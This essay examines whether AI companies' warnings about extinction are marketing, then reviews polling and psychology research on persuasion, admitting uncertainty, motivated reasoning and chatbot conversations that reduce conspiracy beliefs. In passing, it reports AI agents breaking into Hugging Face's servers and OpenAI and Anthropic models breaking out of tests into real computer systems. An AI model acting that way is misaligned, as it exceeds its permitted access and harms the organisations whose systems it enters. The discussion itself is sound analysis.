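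Amodei is the obvious target for this accusation because he wants the government to vet the most advanced systems before companies release them. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that he differs from the rest of the industry on this. If mandatory vetting mainly protected large companies from small ones, other large companies should want it too, but OpenAI's president has helped fund political groups that campaign against state AI laws. Lawmakers can also protect start-ups by applying a rule only to the most expensive models.

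The timing of the warnings looks suspicious as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to go public and might do so as early as mid-October. The Mythos announcement came two months before the filing, and OpenAI is preparing its own offering. But AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning comes shortly before a deal. GPT-2 and the 2023 statement came years before either offering, so plans to go public can't explain why the warnings began.

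### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and turns them into warnings. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg supposedly offers Meta's investors, meaning technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch. Vice later used the word for predictions of AI doom.

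Vinsel was mainly criticising people outside the industry. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* recounts his 2024 complaint that academics who condemn the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, and neglect things that already hurt people. Jones uses "criti-hype" differently, for companies that exaggerate their own faults to show off their power. Independent advocates have nothing to sell, so they aren't guilty of what Jones describes, but they could still be guilty of criti-hype in Vinsel's sense if they believe the companies' boasts too readily.

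Whether they are guilty depends on whether the boasts are true. The mind-control ray is a good joke because Meta's advertising probably can't control anyone's mind. Someone who warns that AI agents can break into a company's servers is describing something that happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Forecasts of extinction are much easier to attack as criti-hype, because they depend on abilities that AI companies promise to build but haven't built yet.

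### What the warnings cost

The newsletter Big Technology disputes that the warnings of September 2026 were marketing. Politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, just when AI companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations and sell shares. Any marketing that produced this result, the newsletter argues, would be "a massive failure". When Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, he cited the fears of "the very people building this technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described the AI companies as "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI before Anthropic's employees spoke out.

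Some of that dislike costs the industry money. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first three months of 2026 amid local resistance. It is hard to say how much of this cost comes from warnings about extinction, since people can oppose a nearby data centre without having heard those warnings.

The harm to the companies also doesn't prove that nobody intended the warnings as marketing. Companies run advertisements that fail, and a warning that frightens voters may still impress investors. The Townhall columnist thinks the warnings belong in a business-school case study of how not to sell a product, but in the same column he accuses Musk of using them to hold back competitors. Both could be true, because a slowdown can hurt a company's sales and hurt its rivals more.

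The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing is plausible when the danger comes from an AI that does its work too well, as with job losses and Mythos's hacking skill. A model that can find flaws in any operating system is frightening in the hands of a criminal, but it is worth a lot to a buyer as long as it follows the buyer's instructions. The charge is less plausible for warnings about loss of control, because a model that breaks into another company when nobody asked it to is a much worse product. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, both companies also had to pause some of their evaluations.

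AI companies' advertisements also suggest that the companies don't use fear of extinction to attract ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes promote AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If companies thought that fear of extinction attracted these customers, they would probably use it in the advertisements they pay for. The commercials don't show what persuades investors.

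### Sincere warnings that also pay

People in this debate often treat sincerity and marketing as opposites. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt by insisting that his former colleagues believe them. Serazio replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it helps sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. He is right that a sincere warning can bring in money, just as a doctor may earn a fee for an operation she sincerely recommends. But if intention doesn't matter, "sales pitch" describes only a warning's effect, and Serazio gives no figures showing that warnings have increased sales or investment.

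Money can distort sincere warnings without anyone lying. For example, ten researchers at a company might each have a different worry, three of which make the product sound impressive and seven of which make it sound unreliable or badly managed. If the publicity department arranges interviews only for the first three researchers, the public will hear only honest statements and still get a false picture. One way to check whether this is happening is to look for unflattering warnings. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is one. Coxon claims that there are more, because many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings are milder than what their leaders believe, which is the opposite of hype. So far, this is one former employee's account of private conversations.

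People who leave AI companies have interests too. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups among the rewards for speaking out, though it adds that they don't invalidate the warnings. Coxon couldn't have been sure of any of these rewards when he gave up his shares, but someone who resigns after seeing how much attention he received would have a better idea of what to expect.

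Readers can judge a company's warning by asking how likely the company would be to issue it if the danger weren't real, which is also the question behind the odds calculation for advocates and inspectors. A company that has already decided to limit a product to a few customers can easily call it dangerous, so that warning is fairly weak evidence. A company probably wouldn't report a break-in by its own agents if nothing had happened, so that report is stronger evidence.

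### What Americans think

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation and just after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

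The gap between the parties was modest. Of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% said the risk was at least moderate, as did 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump, even though Trump had dismissed the fears. The breakdown in TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) adds up to slightly more, 72% and 61%, with 17% of each group choosing "almost certain". The gap was a little wider on whether to pause AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported.

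In Public First's poll, about half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls this group "a loud minority". The accusation is evidently more common among columnists than among the public. The poll seems to have made respondents choose between belief and marketing. If so, it couldn't count people who, like Serazio, think a warning can be both.

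People who call the warnings marketing don't necessarily think AI is safe. Public First found that 26% of respondents called the warnings marketing, but only 22% said the risk was very small or non-existent. So at least a few of the 26% didn't say the risk was that small, though they may have been unsure about it rather than worried. Jones calls the predictions hype but also calls the existential threat "very real", and gives the example of AI that builds biological weapons.

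It is harder to tell whether the warnings caused the fear. Townhall's columnist blames them for a "sea change" since December 2025, but the earlier poll he cites asked a different question, whether people favoured data centres. In polls from 2025, around 60% of people were already worried about losing control of AI. Those polls also asked different questions, so the 63% may or may not be an increase.

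### Does suspicion spread to independent advocates?

Jones published his essay on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that organises marches against the harms of AI. He worries that companies' exaggerations make real risks seem less substantial and leave the public unsure what to believe. People would then distrust campaigners like him because of what the companies had said. This is his opinion, and the Politico poll can't confirm it, because Public First asked only whether AI leaders believe their own warnings, not whether professors, charities or former employees believe theirs.

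Some of this suspicion probably spreads to independent advocates, because many readers can't tell who funds a campaign and because advocates often quote the companies' leaders as their best witnesses, as Sanders did. The argument that even AI's builders are afraid depends on the builders' credibility, so it fails with any listener who thinks they are advertising. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that a first round of messages tried to make catastrophic risks plausible by pointing to other people's warnings, and judges that the attempt fell short. Listeners may have distrusted the people who issued the warnings, or they may have wanted to hear the reasons behind them.

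Suspicion could also help independent advocates. A listener who thinks AI companies will say anything to raise their share price might prefer to hear from someone who owns no shares, and might agree that such companies need supervision. Researchers could test this by giving every participant the same warning, attributed to either a chief executive, a former employee, a university scientist or a campaigner. Half of the participants would first read an article that calls the industry's warnings marketing. If the article lowered belief in the scientist and the campaigner as much as in the chief executive, suspicion would have spread to independent advocates. If only the chief executive lost credibility, independent advocates would do better to stop quoting chief executives.

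## Whether persuasive messages cost their authors trust

AI companies arouse suspicion because of who they are, and changing the wording can't do much about that. But every author can choose how hard a text tries to persuade, and psychologists have tested how this affects trust. A reader may believe a text but distrust its author, or trust one researcher but distrust the field. She may also decide after one bad article that everyone who warns about AI is a crank. Most of the experiments measured trust in the text and its author, and very few measured trust in the field.

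### Two official texts, rewritten

In the most direct test, Kerr and colleagues at Cambridge's Winton Centre rewrote persuasive official texts to follow the five rules for evidence communication. Three of the five researchers had helped write those rules, so they had a reason to hope for a particular result, but the team registered its main measures in advance.

In April 2021, 1,959 British adults under 50 who hadn't yet had a Covid-19 vaccine read one of the two main texts. The persuasive text was a shortened page from the National Health Service website. It encouraged people to get vaccinated, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's choice. It gave the results of a typical trial, including how often side effects occurred, said that nobody knew how long immunity would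 last, and explained that the vaccines don't alter DNA or affect fertility. At 542 words, it was nearly twice as long as the persuasive text.

The other experiment, with 1,034 British adults, was about building a nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy papers and described reliable low-carbon electricity, 10,000 possible jobs and an industry promise to cut building costs. The balanced text kept these benefits and added that nuclear electricity costs more than renewable electricity, that the waste needs long-term storage and that the jobs figure was a low-quality estimate. This time the two texts were about the same length.

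Participants then rated the information and the people who had produced it on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average trust in | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The vaccine differences could easily be chance. The nuclear differences probably aren't, but they are less than a third of a point.

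People's earlier opinions explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. Kerr and colleagues asked participants beforehand what they thought of Covid-19 vaccines or nuclear power. In their statistical model, someone fairly hostile to nuclear power would rate the balanced information almost 0.6 points higher than the persuasive information, while someone fairly keen on it would rate the two about equally. For vaccines, a reader with neutral views would rate the balanced text about a quarter of a point higher. Only the most enthusiastic 14% or so found the persuasive vaccine text slightly more trustworthy, and they trusted both texts a great deal. Most people in the vaccine sample already favoured vaccines, so there were too few sceptics to move the average much.

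Sceptics also argued less in their heads against the balanced texts than against the persuasive ones, and in the vaccine experiment the balanced text made them less angry. Across all participants, though, the persuasive texts didn't arouse noticeably more reactance, which is evidence against the idea that people generally resent attempts to persuade them. But official prose is fairly gentle, and a campaign leaflet might have annoyed more people.

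### Less trusted and more effective

People who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the power station more than people who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the information less. This was true whatever their earlier views on nuclear power. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support before people read the texts, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. In the vaccine experiment, the two groups were about equally willing to be vaccinated.

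Kerr and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Petersen and colleagues whose title reports a similar trade-off, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*.

A campaigner who needs a single vote next month could reasonably take the nuclear result as a reason to persuade, since she would gain support and lose only a little trust. A regulator who expects to issue warnings for the next twenty years has more to lose. The nuclear result also doesn't show that the extra support would last. The persuasive text left out the cost and waste of nuclear power, which opponents would soon have raised in a real public debate. Kerr and colleagues measured trust once, right after people had read a single text. They didn't show the same people what the text had left out and ask again how far they trusted its producers. If persuasion reduces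 trust mainly when people discover an omission, this experiment would have missed most of the loss.

### Admitting uncertainty

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

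In the first experiment, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the writers of the report was almost identical with and without the range, but the sentence lowered it from 4.55 to 4.19.

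Later experiments mostly found that even the sentence did little harm to trust in the source. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of people's answers) and barely changed trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, showing some readers the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" with an unemployment rate of 3.9% made no detectable difference to their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which used Covid-19 statistics and more than 10,000 participants, likewise found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

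The comparison between numbers and words isn't quite fair to words. With a range, readers can see that the figure can't be far off, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit, so readers who saw that phrase had some reason to trust the figure less. In one of the later experiments, adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that it signaled uncertainty.

Admitting uncertainty never significantly increased trust in these experiments either. They show that openness does little harm to trust, but they don't show that it will win over the public, as supporters of the evidence view sometimes suggest. People may also react in opposite ways that cancel out in the averages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which giving a range made the source seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants,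 and dishonest or incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

### Answering the other side

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his own meta-analysis of two-sided messages, which mention objections to their own case. In 42 studies, two-sided messages that refuted the objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, those that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05.

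Both effects are small. In an evenly split audience, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54% agreed after the refutational message and 46% after the one-sided one. A correlation of −0.05 would mean that about 47.5% agreed after the message that left the objections unanswered and 52.5% after the one-sided one. In an experiment on false beliefs about health, reported in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (August 2026), people likewise believed a correction slightly more if it acknowledged the opposing argument before rebutting it.

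On subjects other than consumer advertising, O'Keefe's meta-analysis found that messages that refuted objections were also more credible than one-sided ones, while messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were about as credible as one-sided ones. Leaving an objection unanswered therefore seems to reduce agreement with the author but not the author's credibility, which fits the nuclear experiment fairly well.

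Suppose a campaigner for a pause in AI development writes that a pause could delay new medicines. She will probably lose a few readers if she stops there, but if she adds that her proposal exempts specialised medical systems, she may gain some and will look fairer. The persuasion view and the evidence view therefore support the same text when the writer has a good answer to an objection, but they differ when she doesn't. A persuader then has a reason to drop the objection or invent a weak reply, while someone presenting the evidence has to include it and accept losing some readers.

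*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, from January 2026, suggests that the effect of restating an opponent's view fairly may depend on who is listening. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends doing this before criticising the view, partly so that the opponent feels understood and becomes easier to persuade. But the experiments have mostly tested people watching others argue. A fair restatement may do more good in a private meeting with a sceptical official than in a podcast debate, where the speaker is trying to persuade the listeners rather than the opponent.

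O'Keefe's other findings support the candour view. In 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than otherwise similar messages that left it unstated, with a correlation of about 0.10. The advantage seemed just as large for people who disagreed, even though they might be expected to resent being told what to conclude. Specific recommendations were more persuasive than vague ones by about the same amount. Messages that named their sources or spelled out their arguments in full also did a little better. These studies measured agreement, so they don't show that people trusted the blunter authors more. But they do suggest that someone who wants a pause in AI development has little to gain by not saying so.

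### What the author seems to want

People judge both whether a speaker knows the subject and whether the speaker wants to tell the truth. Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, add that people judge intent quickly, sorting strangers into friends and foes.

Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, in *Communicating climate science*, led some members of the public to think that climate scientists aim to inform people about the consequences of climate change, and others to think that the scientists aim to persuade people to take a particular course of action. Those who thought the scientists wanted to inform trusted them more and were more willing to act to protect the environment. In a further experiment, the effect of the supposed motive depended on the style of the scientists' message.

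This seems to clash with the nuclear experiment, where the persuasive text won more support. But Kerr and colleagues changed what the text contained, while Rabinovich and colleagues changed what people thought its authors were trying to do. Both results can be true if persuasive content increases support but a visible intent to persuade reduces it. The most effective message would then persuade while seeming only to inform. Drug companies that hired ghostwriters for medical journals apparently expected this to work. This should trouble anyone who chooses a method purely by its results, since they would have to favor disguise. An honest persuader has to say what she wants, and so loses that advantage.

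Climate scientists have argued for years about how much credibility they would lose by advocating particular policies, because many of them want to do so but worry that the public will stop believing them. In a well-known 2017 experiment, Kotcher and colleagues tested how publicly advocating a policy affects a climate scientist's credibility. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, reports that the experiment found scientists can advocate policies without losing credibility with the public, particularly widely accepted measures such as reducing carbon dioxide emissions. The scientist did lose credibility for advocating some proposals, including building nuclear power plants. Credibility may therefore depend more on which policy a scientist advocates than on whether they advocate one.

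Later work leaves the question fairly open. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025) gave a large American sample short news reports about climate protests and varied how far a scientist was involved. The scientist's involvement had no effect on any outcome. But every version of the report also explained some of the science behind the protesters' demands, which may have made the scientist's presence redundant. Also, only 29% of those who read about an involved scientist mentioned the involvement when describing the article. *Controversy matters*, a follow-up to the 2017 work, has a different weakness. Participants read a short extract from an opinion piece with nobody arguing against it, whereas a scientist who advocates a policy in public usually meets opponents who question her motives.

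Researchers know even less about the kind of speech that the candour view defends. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025) notes that most studies examine how advocacy affects climate scientists' credibility, and few examine what happens when the scientists talk about their own views and feelings. "I think we might all die" is that kind of statement, because it expresses a belief and a fear but recommends no policy.

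Kerr and colleagues also left out a type of text that would suit many people who work on AI risk. They treated informing and persuading as alternatives, but point out that an author could include everything the five rules require and then openly recommend a course of action. Cotra's separate post about the Hugging Face break-in came close to this. If such a text kept sceptics' trust and won most of the support that a persuasive text does, the dispute between the three views would matter much less in practice.

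### From vaccines to AI risk

Almost none of this research concerns AI risk, and the differences don't all point the same way.

Experts disagree far more about AI than about vaccines. The balanced vaccine text could describe a trial with a known number of patients, but a balanced text about extinction would have to say that some well-informed people put the chance near zero and others above 90%. Unlike the range around an unemployment figure, this uncertainty comes from people contradicting each other. Kerr and colleagues warn that in some experiments, credibility fell when experts conflicted or changed their advice. So the finding that balance doesn't reduce trust may well not hold for AI risk. Hiding the disagreement would also risk losing trust, since a reader can discover it with one search.

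There is also no measured quantity to put a range around. Van der Bles and colleagues ran their experiments on facts about the present and past, such as how many tigers are left, and they acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. It still seems sensible for a forecaster to write "about 10%, and probably between 2% and 30%" instead of "the risk is uncertain and could be higher or lower", because the first version at least gives readers limits. But this advice rests on an analogy with unemployment figures.

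Kerr and colleagues didn't tell participants who had written the texts, so participants could judge the authors only by the wording. Readers of a real warning about AI usually see a name, such as Anthropic, ControlAI or a professor who has signed several open letters. The name might affect trust much more than the wording does, and readers might see a balanced text from a campaign group as a subtler form of campaigning. Or balance might help such a group more than it helped the anonymous authors, because readers wouldn't expect campaigners to volunteer the drawbacks of their own proposals. Both seem plausible, and an experiment could test them by putting different names on the same two texts.

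The research on climate advocacy is most relevant to university scientists who warn about AI, and less so to campaign groups. It suggests that a scientist would risk little credibility by asking for independent safety tests, which most people already favour, but much more by asking for an international ban enforced by air strikes, even if the argument for the ban were sound.

The loss of trust also depends on the audience. In the Public First poll, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If these people resemble the readers who already liked nuclear power, the author of a one-sided warning would lose little trust with most of the public. The author would lose more with the rest, who might include many of the engineers and officials able to act on the risk. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the remedy. Someone who fears AI but opposes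 a pause would be friendly to the opening of a campaign video and hostile to the call for a pause in its last thirty seconds.

Finally, the persuasive texts in these experiments were mild. Kerr and colleagues took theirs from real government sources and say the texts weren't designed to be as persuasive as possible. The persuasive vaccine text even stated that serious side effects were extremely rare, which informs readers as well as reassuring them. "Seven hundred AI agents broke into a company this summer" is much more forceful. The experiments probably underestimate how much trust an aggressive campaign would lose with sceptics, and they may also underestimate how much support it would gain.

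### When others pay the cost

In two of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating the uncertainty of one figure didn't significantly change how much people trusted journalists or government statistics in general. That is mildly reassuring for the evidence view, but nobody seems to have tested persuasion the same way, by having people read a pushy text by one scientist and then asking how much they trust other scientists.

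The closest evidence comes from *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about vaccines. About 35% said that politicians' and scientists' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. If they were right about the cause, officials who oversold one vaccine may have damaged confidence in others that had been in use for decades. But people are poor judges of why they changed their minds, and someone who already disliked vaccines might be inclined to blame the government. The survey also had no comparison group that had heard a more open message.

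*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (2026) describes a worry among environmental scientists that activism could damage their reputation for impartiality, which is why the public listens to them. They fear the long-term loss may exceed whatever activism gains. Supporters of activism reply that the usual ways of influencing policy aren't working, and that scientists who protest show the public how urgent the problem is.

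When groups share a reputation, one can gain by exaggerating even if the groups together lose. In a hypothetical example, ten groups warn about AI, and one runs an exaggerated campaign that gains it 10 units of support. The public then trusts all ten less, so each loses 2 units. The group that ran the campaign has a net gain of 8 units, but the ten together have a net loss of 10. Every group has the same incentive to exaggerate, including those that want the whole field to succeed. The example assumes that the public lumps the groups together. A legislator's assistant who has met only two of them might do so, but people who follow the subject closely probably don't.

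## Whether facts change minds when people have reasons to resist them

Even a trusted author can fail to convince someone who would rather the warning weren't true. An engineer with shares in an AI company would lose money if governments paused AI development, and she might also have to accept that her life's work is dangerous. If people like her judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, carefully presenting the facts may not convince them.

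### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal rely on the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal rely on those most likely to produce the answer they want. The engineer has an accuracy goal when she looks for a bug in her own code, because the code will still fail if she gets the cause wrong. She may have a directional goal when she reads that AI could escape human control. She might then read mostly sceptics, and search an alarming study for flaws that she would overlook in a reassuring one.

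Kunda also argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that seems reasonable. Evidence therefore still matters to someone with a directional goal, because each solid fact against the conclusion they want makes it harder to justify.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that skilled people may be better at getting around this limit. They gave Americans a table showing how patients fared with and without a skin cream. In an invented example of such a table, 225 of the 300 patients who use the cream get better, compared with 85 of the 100 who don't. The cream seems to work at a glance because 225 is the larger number, but 75% improve with it and 85% without it. People who were good with numbers read the table correctly more often than others. When the team relabelled it as data on gun control and crime, the numerate did much better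 if the correct answer suited their politics than if it didn't, so numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other more than less numerate ones did. Kahan had already found a similar pattern in opinions about climate change, where the people with the most scientific knowledge and numerical skill were the most divided.

If people are defending an identity, more data may only give the cleverest of them more material for counterarguments. Supporters of persuasion can therefore argue that it matters more who delivers the message and what the listener would have to give up by accepting it. A conservative who ignores a professor's warning about AI might listen to a retired general who presents the same facts as a matter of national security. Party loyalty may be less of an obstacle than it is for climate change, because the party gap on AI risk is small, but engineers, investors and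 people who pride themselves on their optimism about technology also have identities to defend.

### The backfire effect

In a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. This became known as the backfire effect. If it were common, even a careful summary of the evidence on AI risk could make the people who most needed to read it more resistant to it.

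In *The elusive backfire effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They covered 52 issues, chosen because they were polarised enough to make backfire likely, but no correction produced it. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum had moved at least part of the way towards the facts. They didn't dismiss motivated reasoning, because people were most willing to accept corrections that contradicted the other side. Wanting to reach a particular conclusion seems to affect how far people move towards the facts, but rarely seems to make them move away.

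However, people can accept a corrected fact without changing their opinion. Someone can accept that Iraq had no such weapons and still think the war was right. The engineer can likewise accept every detail of the Hugging Face break-in and still oppose a pause.

### Moving together while staying apart

People can also seem to have ignored facts that changed their minds. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will become hard to control, and a worried reader thinks the chance is 80%. Both read a study and agree that its result was twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the same odds calculation that applied to inspectors and advocates, the sceptic should move to 33% and the worried reader to 89%. They have responded to the evidence in the same way, but a pollster who surveyed them only afterwards would find them 56 points apart and might conclude that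 the study had changed neither person's mind.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argued in his 2023 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, that when opposed groups receive the same information, both usually move in the direction it supports, and the gap between them stays roughly as wide as before. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites his work against earlier scholars who doubted that facts could change political attitudes much. The result stated in its title is hard to reconcile with that older view, since many Republicans had strong partisan reasons to doubt that American elections were honest.

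Coppock's finding means communicators should judge themselves by a lower standard. A report on AI risk that moves sceptics and believers by five points each has informed both groups, even though they still disagree. But a campaigner who needs a majority may still not get one, because a sceptic who moves from 20% to 33% may not change her vote.

### Motive or mistrust

Some people resist evidence, and it is hard to tell why. Many researchers say that American liberals and conservatives disagree about climate change because people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. James Druckman and Mary McGrath review this research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) and argue that the evidence fits another explanation equally well, in which everyone is trying to be accurate but people disagree about which evidence is credible.

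Two readers who both think there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and who want only to be right, can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarming paper. One sees safety researchers as careful inspectors and thinks an alarming result is four times as likely if the danger is real, so that reader's estimate should rise to 50%. The other sees them as committed advocates and thinks the result is only 1.1 times as likely, so his estimate should rise only to 22%. He reasoned correctly from what he believes about the researchers, though he looks stubborn. Someone who wanted to believe AI is safe could reach the same 22% by telling himself that the researchers are biased.

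Kahan's table has the same ambiguity. A person with good reasons to think that gun control reduces crime may sensibly recheck a table that suggests otherwise, just as a chemist who gets an impossible reading checks the instrument before abandoning the theory. Numerate people would be better at finding an error in their first reading of the table, so those on opposite sides would end up further apart than less numerate people.

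Motive and mistrust call for different remedies. If the engineer resists because a pause threatens her job, a stronger study won't help much, since she will find another objection. A campaigner would do better to make the conclusion less threatening, for example by explaining that a pause would exempt her kind of work, or that making AI safe will need engineers. If she resists because she thinks safety researchers always raise false alarms, talking about her job wouldn't address her mistrust and might confirm her suspicion that she is hearing a sales pitch. She needs evidence she can check herself, or a record of cases in which the same researchers investigated an alarm and reported that it was false.

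A trusted messenger could help whether people resist facts because they distrust the source or because they want to reach a different conclusion, so experiments that change only the messenger can't separate these explanations. If conservatives believe a general more than a professor, the general may make the conclusion feel compatible with being a conservative, or conservatives may think generals are more honest. Researchers could learn more by giving people evidence they can verify without trusting anyone. People who only distrust the source should then change their minds, while those who want a different conclusion should keep looking for reasons to reject the evidence.

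Communicators are biased too, since it is more flattering to think that critics are protecting their egos than that they have noticed something untrustworthy. A campaigner who assumes motivated reasoning too quickly will change her framing when she should show her sources.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether facts can move resistant people, because many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy needs, such as a wish for control or for feeling unique. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier debunking attempts had failed because standard rebuttals rarely address the evidence a particular believer relies on. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and their evidence differs from person to person.

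Costello and his co-authors asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which was given each person's explanation, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. In the first experiment, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. When the researchers asked participants in the first experiment again two months later, the effect hadn't faded.

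Even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points, though this was a smaller drop than among other participants. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the conversation didn't significantly reduce their belief. This group was too small to prove much, but the result fits the idea that people were responding to the strength of the evidence.

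The journal Science later issued an expression of concern about the paper behind these figures. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with slightly smaller samples, 748 and 1,346 people, and still reported a fall in belief of about 20%. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may have changed a little. Nyhan, one of the two researchers who had reported the backfire effect, has reproduced the result with his students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

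Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, doubts that the result overturns the older theories. He told Science News in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs behind the beliefs remain, and that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He is right that most still believed it. In the original analysis of the first experiment, only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale. But belief still fell by 12 to 17 points in eight minutes, so people's motives didn't make them immune to facts.

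### What did the persuading

A chatbot that argues politely for eight minutes does several things besides supplying facts. *Just the facts*, a follow-up study with 1,297 participants, tested some of these elements separately by giving the AI different instructions. The effect persisted when people knew the AI aimed to change their minds, and when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational approach.

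The messenger seems to have mattered less than the persuasion view would predict. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, whom they might see as less neutral than an AI. Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that factual conversations with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also substantially reduced beliefs tied to group hatred among 1,224 American adults who endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. Those who had disliked Jews at the start also came to view them more favourably.

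Reading a fact sheet changed minds much less than talking to a chatbot. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to a chatbot for at least five rounds, and others read a sheet of 15 referenced facts. The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. It was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet, which implies that the sheet lowered belief by only about 1 point. When little was known about an event, the chatbot relied more on warning people against jumping to conclusions and asking them to question their own evidence.

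This is evidence against using a balanced leaflet to change minds, but it doesn't show that evidence could not have persuaded the sceptics. Most of a leaflet covers questions its reader didn't ask. For example, someone who thinks a video proves that a shooting was staged wants to hear about that video.

### More facts, and more false ones

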